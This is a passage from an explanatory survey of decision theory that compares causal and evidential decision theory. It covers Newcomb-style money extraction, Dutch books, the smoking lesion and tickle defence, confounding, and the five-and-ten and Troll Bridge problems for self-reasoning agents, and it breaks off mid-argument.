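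Causal decision theorists have a good account of the regret in this story. Wherever the agent goes, she will think that she would have lived in the other city. Gibbard and Harper attribute this to her predicament, not to a fault in the theory. On Joyce's account, by the time she acts she has used all the relevant information freely available to her, and her later regret depends on learning where she went. This is much less convincing as a defence of refusing the coin, because she already knows when she refuses it that going without it means death.

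Levinstein and Soares describe another case in which deliberation can't change CDT's answer. The agent values immortality at 1,000 and can now also climb Mount Olympus, though the climb itself lowers her utility by 1,001. If she dies there, she gets a conversation with the gods, which she values at 1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
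| Stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is the worst option in every column, so every standard version of CDT forbids it. But Death will be wherever she is, so she gets 500 given that she climbs and nothing given that she goes to either city. Causal decision theorists who use dominance to defend two-boxing have to accept the same argument against climbing.

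### Selling boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets at least $1,000. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal decision theorist pays to play and expects to lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer can't choose at random in a way that the seller couldn't foresee.

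If the buyer takes the first box, he finds money in it only if the seller was wrong, so his expected loss is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. The second box is no better, so EDT recommends buying neither.

An agent who follows CDT relies on his credences about what is already in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take neither box, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would take it, so his credence that it does is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two credences add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. He calculates that buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he updates on his choice and agrees with the seller that he has probably bought an empty box.

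The scheme works even if the seller is much less accurate. At 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal calculation would still give an expected gain of at least $0.05, while the buyer would lose about $0.055 on average. People are probably predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

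They extend the story into a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and he knows that he will buy one. Because he isn't making Tuesday's choice yet, he predicts its result as an onlooker would and expects to lose $0.25. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

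Two-boxers often say that you should never choose an act if you know of a specific alternative that would leave you better off. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences of choices. The buyer who pays on Monday violates that version, because he can identify a better sequence in advance.

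A causal decision theorist might answer that choices made at different times needn't fit together. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT would pay, before the predictor examines her, to bind herself to one-boxing, because that would help to cause a favourable prediction. Afterwards she would take both boxes. Most decision theorists don't think this refutes CDT, and EDT's advice changes similarly when an agent can see into the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in Newcomb's problem the agent loses her influence over the prediction between the two times, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Their reply is persuasive, and even if it failed, the causal decision theorist would still have to explain the single sale, where there is only one choice.

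Other defenders would let the buyer toss a coin. If the seller can't predict the result, the buyer makes money. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box, so a buyer can follow CDT and never randomise. A ratificationist would insist on the coin, because no other option still looks best once the buyer has decided on it. If he decides on one box, he should prefer the other, and if he decides on neither, he should expect money in both. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, tossing the coin also stops looking best once he has decided on it.

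Causal decision theorists could also change their theory so that the buyer should follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. This prevents the Dutch book but not the expected loss in the single sale, and it has an odd consequence. Suppose an agent has to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have chosen at her first decision, she one-boxes, but only because she had to decide about the peppermint before the predictor examined her.

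A more promising change drops the assumption that the buyer has one exact set of credences. He might consider several sets, including one that makes the first box probably empty and another that makes the second box probably empty. If he judges each option by the set on which it does worst, he buys nothing, and he can still two-box in Newcomb's problem. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends a related idea for unstable cases with a safe option. Solomon shows that CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. But mild risk aversion won't protect the buyer from a better predictor. With 99% accuracy, the seller could put $90 in the boxes and still expect a profit of $0.10 on each sale, while the buyer would see at least an even chance of gaining $89 against the risk of losing $1.

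### Demski's Dutch book

The researcher Abram Demski found another way to take money from an agent who follows CDT. The version in *Dutch-Booking CDT* starts from Death in Damascus. As part of the same act as choosing a city, the agent may pay $1 for a bet that returns $3 if she survives. Her causal calculation gives her about a 50% chance of survival, so she values the bet at $0.50 more than it costs and takes it. Once she has acted, she is sure that Death will find her and that the bet is worthless. Someone then offers her $0.50 to take the other side, and she accepts, which leaves her with a loss of $0.50. She can foresee this, but the second offer will arrive whether or not she makes the first bet, so she still calculates that the first bet adds $0.50.

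Demski has since replaced this with a more general argument, which requires only an action that the agent might take and whose causal and conditional expected utilities differ. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is such an action. Suppose an agent's credence that she will one-box is 0.1, so her credence that the box is full is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. A bookmaker offers her a bet that applies only if she one-boxes. If she does, she pays $1.08, and she receives $10 if the box is full. Before choosing, she treats her own choice like any other uncertain event, so she values the bet at 0.1 × (0.99 × $10 − $1.08), or about $0.88, and buys it for $0.50.

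While she is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $0.25. The causal calculation leaves her credence in a full box at 0.108, so if she one-boxes, the bet is worth 0.108 × $10 − $1.08 = $0. If she two-boxes, the bet won't apply. She therefore sells the bet whether she one-boxes or two-boxes, and has lost $0.25.

This argument assumes that the bets don't change what she is likely to do. It also fails against an agent who is certain that she will two-box, since a bet on one-boxing is then worth nothing to her from the start. If her credence in one-boxing is tiny, she can lose only a tiny amount. Many causal decision theorists would say that an agent who has understood Newcomb's problem is certain, or almost certain, that she will two-box. In the first version, Demski concluded that causal and conditional expectations ought to agree, and that causality should therefore include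 logical connections between an agent and whatever predicts or resembles it. He was unsure how much weight a Dutch book deserves, and he doesn't treat the result as a simple victory for EDT. Agents who lose their memories raise further difficulties. There are Dutch books against those who follow EDT, and *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives a combined one against CDT.

### Betting on the past and on the laws

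All of these cases involve predictors, and a causal decision theorist may doubt that such predictors exist. Ahmed's cases about determinism don't involve predictors. In one, the agent must choose between two bets on a proposition P. The first wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past was one that would cause her to take the second bet now.

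She can't affect the distant past, and the first bet pays more whether P is true or false, so according to CDT she should take it. But if she takes the first bet, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes the second, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance if she is sure of determinism.

Ahmed's other case is about the laws themselves. The agent is almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true, and someone will pay her for correctly saying whether it is. She should obviously say yes. But the causal calculation, as with the deterministic twins, allows a small break in the laws. If L is true and she is going to say yes, saying no would have broken L, so "no" would have been correct too. If L is true and she is going to say no, she will be wrong, but "yes" would also have been wrong, because saying it would have broken L. The two answers therefore pay the same if L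 is true, and "no" pays more if L is false, so the calculation favours "no" however confident she is in L.

The philosopher Howard Sobel proposed one repair. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* discusses a man for whom it is true that, if he gave $1,000 to charity, he would have devoted his life to a mistake. The standard formula counts this against giving the money. Sobel's rule counts a result only if the act would cause it or if it would hold anyway. Saying "no" wouldn't cause L to be false, so the rule lets the agent say "yes". It doesn't help with the bet on the past, because the past would have been the same anyway and the first bet still looks better. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, also think the fault lies in the usual way of assessing what would happen if one acted otherwise, not in CDT itself.

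Kment proposes that an agent who assumes determinism should use EDT. This handles both cases, because she then takes the second bet and affirms L. The drawback is that her choice may depend on whether she has determinism in mind.

Adam Elga argued that no theory that works by supposing each act in turn can both let an agent affirm a deterministic theory she believes and always tell her to take a causally dominant option. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies by treating the laws of nature as a kind of predictor. She gets around an assumption in Elga's proof by using the instability familiar from Death in Damascus, where the causal value of an act changes with the agent's credence that she will perform it. If the laws are like a predictor, a two-boxer can accept losing a dollar on a bet about the past for the same reason that she accepts an empty box. This position is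 consistent, but a two-boxer who takes it can no longer hope that such losses happen only to people who meet improbably good predictors.

### Imposing a theory on a population

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, reports that cases like these have not moved most causal decision theorists, and calls the dispute an impasse. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, attributes part of the trouble to people saying that one theory does better than another without saying what doing better means. He proposes to judge a theory as a policy-maker might, by the average utility people in a population would get if education or regulation made them all follow it. This average is E(U(d)), where U(d) is the utility that a person would get if an intervention set her decision theory to d.

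Sjölander proves his main results under two assumptions. The first is that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses. An agent that follows EDT knows the true average utility among people who take each action, and an agent that follows CDT knows what the average would be if everyone took it. The second is that a theory affects utility only through the actions it recommends. If both hold, CDT does at least as well as EDT. What Sjölander calls personal decision theory, on which an agent takes the action that would be best for her in particular, does better still. Suppose that smoking would make 70% of people happy and 30% miserable, that abstaining would make the first group miserable and the second happy, and that happiness has utility 1 and misery 0. With CDT everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7, whereas with personal decision theory each person takes the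 action that makes her happy and the average is 1.

The assumption about correct beliefs is demanding, especially for personal decision theory, where each agent has to know exactly what would result from each of her options. Sjölander simply keeps it for Newcomb's problem, but the other assumption can fail there. If a change in someone's decision theory also changes what the predictor expects, that change affects whether box B is full other than through her action, and the theorems no longer apply.

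He therefore compares the theories directly. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let c and e be the probabilities that the predictor expects two-boxing after everyone adopts CDT or EDT. Provided that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, the averages are

CDT: x + z × (1 − c)

EDT: z × (1 − e)

CDT does better when c − e is less than x / z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor is still 99% accurate after the change, c − e is 0.98, and EDT agents get $990,000 on average while CDT agents get $11,000. If she bases her predictions only on people's age, sex and education, which don't change when they adopt a new decision theory, c and e are equal and CDT agents get $1,000 more on average.

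Sjölander's measure settles some cases that the argument from riches left open, but an evidential decision theorist needn't accept it. It is based on what would happen if someone intervened on people's theories, so it applies the causal standard to theories instead of acts. She might prefer to compare people who already follow each theory. Suppose that a certain education tends to make people follow EDT, and that the predictor fills the box for anyone who has had it. Followers of EDT would then be richer on average, even though converting everyone else to EDT would make each of them $1,000 poorer.

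## Can correlations mislead an agent that conditions on its own action?

Newcomb's problem is a poor test of EDT, because people disagree about the right choice. Causal decision theorists point to a case with the same structure in which nearly everyone agrees on the right choice and EDT seems to recommend the wrong one. Defenders of EDT mostly reply that the agent's credences are at fault, not the rule.

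### The smoking lesion

Brian Skyrms published the smoking lesion problem in 1980. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. Smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000, even if she will die soon, and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

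Gibbard and Harper noticed that a problem like this is Newcomb's problem with the names changed.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposed to take one box, or both | No lesion, or lesion |
| Takes one box, or both | Refrains, or smokes |
| Predictor expects one box, or both | No cancer, or cancer |
| Box B is full, or empty | Lives, or dies |

If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the figures are the same too. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so an agent who follows EDT refrains. She would refrain even if the correlation were much weaker. Each percentage point that smoking adds to her credence that she has the lesion lowers her chance of living by 0.98 points, which is worth $9,800 to her, so a difference of just over a tenth of a point outweighs the $1,000 pleasure of smoking. An agent who follows CDT treats her chance of having the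 lesion as the same whether or not she smokes, so she finds smoking worth $1,000 more and smokes.

Two-boxers argue by analogy from the case. They say that refraining from smoking is plainly irrational because it can't remove the lesion, and that one-boxing likewise can't put money in the box. Gibbard and Harper held that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a follower of CDT would treat the two cases differently if she could bind herself in advance. She would gladly commit to one-boxing before the forecast but refuse to commit to not smoking, however early the offer came. A two-boxer can accept this and still take both boxes once the forecast has been made. But the comparison does show that the two problems differ in some way the table leaves out. FDT builds on that difference by treating a forecast as dependent on the agent's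 decision function and a lesion as independent of it.

### The tickle defence

The calculation for EDT assumes that the agent learns about the lesion only from whether she smokes. In the 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells objected that she would already have learned about it from whether she feels an urge to smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle".

1. The lesion affects whether people smoke only by making them want to.
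2. The agent knows how much she wants to smoke.
3. So once she has taken that desire into account, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion.
4. Her chance of living is then the same whether she smokes or refrains, and EDT recommends smoking.

Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of people with it crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of people without it. An agent who notices a craving should have credence 0.9 that she has the lesion. Her chance of living is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, so she expects $108,000 if she refrains and $109,000 if she smokes. The craving is very bad news, but she has it whether or not she smokes.

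Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, puts the defence in causal terms, using a gene instead of a lesion. The craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so holding the craving fixed removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, just as holding the gene fixed would. In other words, the craving "screens off" smoking from cancer.

The defence is weakest in assuming that the agent knows what she wants, since people are often mistaken about their own desires. But it is difficult to describe a lesion that avoids the defence by causing smoking other than through her desires. If the lesion makes her hand reach for a cigarette after she has decided against one, it is correlated with her movements but not with her decision. If it interferes with her reasoning, she is no longer choosing by EDT.

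Yudkowsky and Soares encounter this difficulty when they write the problem out in full. They have to give the agent one of two utility functions, under which smoking is worth either $1,000 or −$1, and assume that she can't tell which is hers. Eells had complained that this makes the case contrived, and they agree. They add that the agent's credences would be false if everyone around her followed EDT, because none of these people would smoke and so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. Her credences could be accurate only if the people around her decided in some other way and she didn't know it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, even though their own theory handles it well.

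That concession matters because the smoking lesion was supposed to be the uncontroversial case. Without it, critics need an agent who has accurate credences, knows her own desires and still chooses badly. Yudkowsky and Soares think they have one in a blackmail case, where a follower of EDT pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Their case is an objection to EDT itself, while the smoking lesion, at least in its original form, is an objection to credences the agent shouldn't have.

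### Ratification

A follower of EDT can also smoke under Jeffrey's ratificationism, which requires that an act still look best once the agent has decided on it. The agent conditions on her decision and then compares carrying it out with doing something else at the last moment. If the lesion is correlated with her decision, a last-minute change of act may give no further evidence about the lesion. In that case, smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking whichever decision she conditions on, so only the decision to smoke is ratifiable.

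The same procedure turns a one-boxer into a two-boxer. Suppose the predictor foresees decisions with 99% accuracy but can't foresee a slip between the decision and the act.

| Supposed decision | Takes only box B | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Take both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The ratificationist compares cells within a row, as CDT does. The decision to take both boxes passes the test, but the decision to take one box fails, because after making it she would do better to take both.

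This result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor is 99% accurate about the final act, even when the agent slips, then someone who decides on one box but takes both will probably find box B empty. Whichever decision the agent makes, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so only one-boxing is ratifiable. Ratification therefore brings EDT into line with CDT when the agent's decision screens off the act from everything else the agent cares about, but not when the predictor can foresee slips between decision and act.

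Yudkowsky and Soares describe ratification, and a later version of Eells's defence, as ways of arriving at credences that make the agent certain she won't one-box. She then can't condition on one-boxing, so she takes both boxes. This is a serious drawback for anyone whose reason for liking EDT is that one-boxers get rich.

The original tickle defence doesn't have that drawback. One-boxers and two-boxers want money equally, so an agent who knows that she wants money hasn't learned what the predictor foresaw. The predictor bases the prediction on how she reasons, and her choice remains evidence about what is in the box until she has finished reasoning. So a follower of EDT who knows her desires, but not yet the outcome of her deliberation, can both smoke and take one box. Gibbard and Harper's claim that nobody can consistently do both holds only if the agent knows equally little about the lesion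 and the prediction.

### Data about other people

An agent's conditional credences usually come partly from data on what happened to other people, who may have acted for reasons that don't apply to her. Suppose that 10% of people burn easily in the sun, and 90% of them wear sunscreen, compared with 10% of everyone else. Sunscreen halves the risk of sunburn for both groups.

| | Risk if one burns easily | Risk if one doesn't | Risk in the whole population |
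|---|---|---|---|
| Wears sunscreen | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Goes without | 60% | 10% | 10.6% |

People who wear sunscreen get burned more often, because half of them burn easily, compared with about 1% of the people who go without. Skin type is a confounder, a variable that affects both the choice and the outcome. The reversal in the final column is an example of Simpson's paradox.

An agent who doesn't know her skin type would go without sunscreen if she took her conditional credences from the final column. But many of the people in the data wore sunscreen because they knew they burned easily, and she can't be choosing for that reason. Her credence that she burns easily should be 0.1 whether or not she wears sunscreen. Her risk is then 7.5% with sunscreen and 15% without, so EDT recommends wearing it. If she relied on the final column, she would be generalising to herself from the wrong group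 of people, or reference class. Vassend calls the version of EDT that uses the raw frequencies "naive". A "sophisticated" version in effect holds the confounders fixed.

Critics of EDT offer a harder example from medicine. Doctors can give patients with HIV a combination of drugs, called HAART, at two stages. They choose at random who gets the drugs at the first stage, then record each patient's vital signs and use them to choose who gets the drugs at the second. Nobody records the patients' underlying health, which affects both their vital signs and their survival. The doctors must now decide whether to plan to treat a new patient, whose vital signs they won't be able to measure, at both stages or at neither.

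Suppose that 40% of patients treated at the first stage have poor vital signs afterwards, compared with 60% of untreated patients. At the second stage, doctors treat 90% of patients with poor signs and 10% of those with good signs. Among patients treated at both stages, 50% of those with poor signs and 10% of those with good signs die. Among patients treated at neither stage, 60% of those with poor signs and 20% of those with good signs die. Three ways of using these data give different answers.

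| Method | Deaths if treated twice | Deaths if never treated |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the patients who were treated twice with those never treated | 44% | 26% |
| Average over vital signs as they were among all patients | 30% | 40% |
| Average over vital signs as the first decision would leave them | 26% | 44% |

The simple comparison makes the drugs look deadly, because doctors gave the second treatment mostly to patients who were already ill. Averaging over the vital signs of all patients, half of which were poor, removes that bias. But it ignores the fact that the first treatment improves a patient's vital signs, so it makes the drugs look less useful than they are. The last method is correct. For a patient treated twice, with v standing for her vital signs, it is

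P(death under the plan) = Σ P(death | treated twice, v) × P(v | treated at the first stage)

which here is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26.

Comparing only patients with the same vital signs can also mislead. A patient whose signs are poor even after the first treatment probably has a more severe underlying illness than an untreated patient with the same signs, so the comparison makes the first treatment look worse than it is.

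The critics argue that nobody could find the correct formula from the frequencies alone. Finding it requires knowing that the first treatment was random, that doctors relied on vital signs at the second stage, and that the first treatment affects those signs. Different causal structures can fit the same frequencies and call for different treatment. If A causes B and B causes C, changing A will change C. The data might look the same if C caused B and B caused A, but then changing A would not change C. The critics conclude that a follower of EDT must either give the wrong treatment or use causal reasoning and stop following EDT.

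An evidential decision theorist can reject both alternatives. EDT tells the doctor to use her credence that this patient will die given that she treats her, and that credence should reflect everything she knows. She can have credences about causal hypotheses just as she has credences about anything else, and she can average over them:

P(death | treat, data) = Σ P(G | data) × P(death | treat, data, G)

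where each G is a hypothesis about what causes what. Since she is choosing a plan without any sign of the patient's hidden health, her choice isn't evidence about it. Under each hypothesis, conditioning on the plan then gives the same answer as intervening to carry it out.

This answers the objection to the rule, but it weakens the argument that EDT is better because it doesn't need the notion of causal influence. The doctor needs beliefs about causes to get the right credences.

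She needs to condition only on what she knows, which includes her cravings in the lesion problem but not her predisposition in Newcomb's problem. That predisposition is a confounder, because it affects both her choice and the contents of the box. If she held every confounder fixed, known or unknown, she would effectively be following CDT and would take both boxes.

### Acts that make no difference

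Vassend argues that adjusting for confounders doesn't always correct EDT's recommendations, even in ordinary cases without predictors or lesions. Sometimes the best act is one that won't influence the outcome, and he claims that under EDT such an act can never be best.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has an 80% chance of recovering if she does nothing and a 40% chance if she gives him a certain drug. If she is equally likely to do either, her overall credence that he will recover is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The natural way to express in probabilities that doing nothing has no influence is to say that the patient's chance of recovery given that she does nothing equals his overall chance. But the overall chance is a weighted average of the chances given each act, so an act that matches the average can't be better than every alternative. At 80%, doing nothing counts as evidence of recovery,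 as if it were a mild cure. Holding confounders fixed doesn't help, because the same averaging applies within each group of similar patients. In causal terms there is no puzzle, because only the drug does harm.

EDT still gives the doctor the right advice, because 80% is more than 40%. Vassend objects that EDT can't represent the doctor's reason, which is that doing nothing will leave the patient as he is. An evidential decision theorist might answer that EDT is a rule for choosing and doesn't have to explain how an agent arrives at her credences. Vassend thinks that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the difference between EDT and CDT disappears. That seems wrong for Newcomb's problem, where an agent can use everything she knows about causes and still have credence 0.99 that the box is full given that she one-boxes, and 0.01 given that she two-boxes.

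Vassend also points out that people often have no precise credences and may have to rely on this sort of inference. This is a better argument, but the doctor doesn't need precise figures to follow EDT here. She only has to judge that recovery is more likely given that she does nothing than given that she uses the drug. That leaves his view that a complete theory of rational action should capture why an act is rational as well as which act is rational. This view gives those who accept it a reason to want causal notions in the theory, but it doesn't provide a case in which EDT chooses badly.

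### Robots that don't know what they want

Demski tried to repair the smoking lesion problem so that it would survive the objections to the original. He imagines equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Each robot uses its utilities to calculate what to do, but the part that holds its beliefs can't access those utilities or observe the calculation, so the robot has no tickle to notice. Each robot also occasionally acts at random, say by smoking 1% of the time, so that it can always condition on either act.

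Suppose that all the robots follow EDT. The ones that dislike smoking smoke only at random. If the smoke-lovers did the same, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would have no reason to abstain. If they all smoked, almost every smoker would be a smoke-lover, so a robot that smoked would expect to be destroyed. In equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. Then 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of abstainers. That difference of 10 percentage points in the chance of destruction lowers expected utility by 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking.

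So the smoke-lovers nearly always abstain, and the hunter destroys them anyway. If they followed CDT, they would smoke and gain 10. Unlike the original problem, this one stays consistent in a population where everyone follows EDT. Demski grants that this is a bad way to design an agent, but he thinks it fairly represents one kind of human ignorance about values and is not an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems.

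One reply changes the payoffs so that CDT does worse instead. Suppose the robots no longer mind being destroyed, but smoking later causes an illness worth −100 to any robot still alive. A smoke-lover would gain 10 by smoking, because the hunter will destroy it before it gets ill. A smoke-lover that follows CDT has credence 0.5 that it is one, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 100) = −40 and abstains. One that follows EDT reasons that a robot of the other kind would have no motive to smoke, so if it smokes it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. It therefore values smoking at nearly 10 and smokes.

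A causal decision theorist can defend abstaining here. Imagine a magic sword that helps good people and curses evil ones. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to be good or evil would be reckless to pick it up. She might infer that she is good from a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it, but that feeling would be a tickle, and the robots don't have any. On this view, CDT chooses well given the robot's ignorance, while EDT illegitimately uses information about the robot's desires.

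Both versions cause trouble because a robot's credences and utilities don't match. A smoke-lover thinks it might not be one, but uses a smoke-lover's utilities even when calculating what would happen in that case. Suppose that each robot instead used the utilities it would have in each case. In Demski's version, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −1 = 4.5 more than abstaining. Both kinds of robot would do the same calculation, so smoking would no longer be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and EDT and CDT would both recommend it. In the version with the illness, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −100 = −45, and both theories would recommend abstaining. The robots would still make mistakes because they still wouldn't know what they want, but switching theories wouldn't prevent any of those mistakes.

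## How can an agent condition on an action it will not take?

EDT cannot assign a value to an action that the agent is certain it won't take, because when P(a) is zero, the formula for P(o | a) divides zero by zero. This is why Demski's robots occasionally smoke at random.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out this problem in 1977. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that it will take the $1. The conditional expected utility of taking the $1 is $1, but that of taking the $100 is undefined, so the agent can't conclude that taking the $100 would be better. If the agent then takes the only action it can evaluate, it takes the $1, as it was certain it would.

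A sensible agent wouldn't start with that belief, but it would have the same problem. If it knows that it prefers more money, it should be certain that it will take the $100, and then it can't work out what taking the $1 is worth. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take. An agent in such a world can therefore evaluate fewer of its options as it comes to understand itself better.

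CDT doesn't have this gap. It always gives an answer, because an intervention sets the act directly, however improbable the act is. Christiano began his second post, *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible*, by calling this "one important argument in favor of CDT" and admitting that he had left it out of his first. Jessica Taylor had made the argument in a comment on the first post. She quotes the comment in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* and adds that CDT has trouble here too, because in a deterministic world it allows a break in the laws of nature, which might have important effects besides changing the action.

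### A small chance of error

The usual defence of EDT is that no agent should be completely certain of what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein reply with the example of an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of its options and takes the better one only if cosmic rays interfere with it.

In a later version of the case, the agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it decides, and if it learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent is certain it will decide on the $1. Then it will take the $100 only if a ray hits it, so taking the $100 is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900, while taking the $1 is worth $1. An agent that follows EDT therefore takes the $1. Rarer rays wouldn't change this, because the probability of a ray cancels out when the agent conditions on taking the $100.

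The agent's credences are accurate here, so defenders of EDT can't blame them as they could in the smoking lesion problem. Whenever this agent takes the $100, a ray has hit it and it loses $900. A CDT agent takes the $100 because its choice doesn't affect whether a ray has hit it, and by doing so regularly it removes the correlation between taking the $100 and being hit.

However, the agent gets stuck only if it is nearly certain what it will *decide*. The table shows the value of taking the $100 for different credences that the agent's deliberation will favour the $100. Taking the $1 is worth about $1 in every row.

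| Credence that it will decide on the $100 | Credence that a ray has hit it, given that it takes the $100 | Value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | −$400 |
| 10 in a million | 0.09 | about $9 |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | about $100 |

A credence of just over nine in a million is enough for EDT to recommend the $100. An evidential decision theorist can fairly say that an agent still deliberating should never be as certain as the first two rows require. But the agent's forecast of its own decision should not affect a choice between $1 and $100, and under EDT it does. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT has a bigger fault than undefined probabilities. Even when the conditional probabilities are defined, they can reflect what might lead the agent to take an action, which is irrelevant to what the action would achieve.

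### Five and ten

Uncertainty about one's own decision is harder to justify for a program that can reason about its own code. In the five-and-ten problem, such a program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It searches for the proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also express claims about what programs do. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

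This is unsafe because in formal logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. The program can also prove this statement because of Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S" only if it also proves S. This holds even though the conditional only means that PA's proofs of S are reliable. For example, if S is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to saying that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers both theorems.

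Now let S be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. The program finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.
5. PA can reproduce these steps from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

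The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. It has proved nothing false. It can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10, and the two results don't conflict, because together they imply only that it won't take the $10. Researchers call a proof like this spurious. A real program would have to stop searching at some point, but a time limit doesn't reliably prevent the problem, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources.

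The standard remedy is the "chicken rule", which makes the program immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Suppose again that PA proves S. PA also proves that taking the $10 yields $10, so it proves that the program won't take the $10. The rule then makes the program take the $10, so S is false. Step 4 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If PA is consistent, the program never finds a proof that triggers the rule, and it takes the $10.

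The chicken rule keeps the program from ruling out any of its actions. But the program would trigger the rule only if its logic were inconsistent, so supposing an action it won't take can mean supposing that arithmetic contains a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call suppositions of something logically impossible "counterpossibles". They argue that an agent embedded in its environment needs a theory of them, and discuss one attempt that uses graphs and one that uses proof search.

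### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which this feature of the chicken rule harms the agent. The agent must decide whether to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, he blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

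Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the agent could just cross. But it can prove that crossing would end in an explosion.

1. Suppose the agent crosses, having proved that crossing leads to −10.
2. It would cross only if it had also proved a better payoff for crossing.
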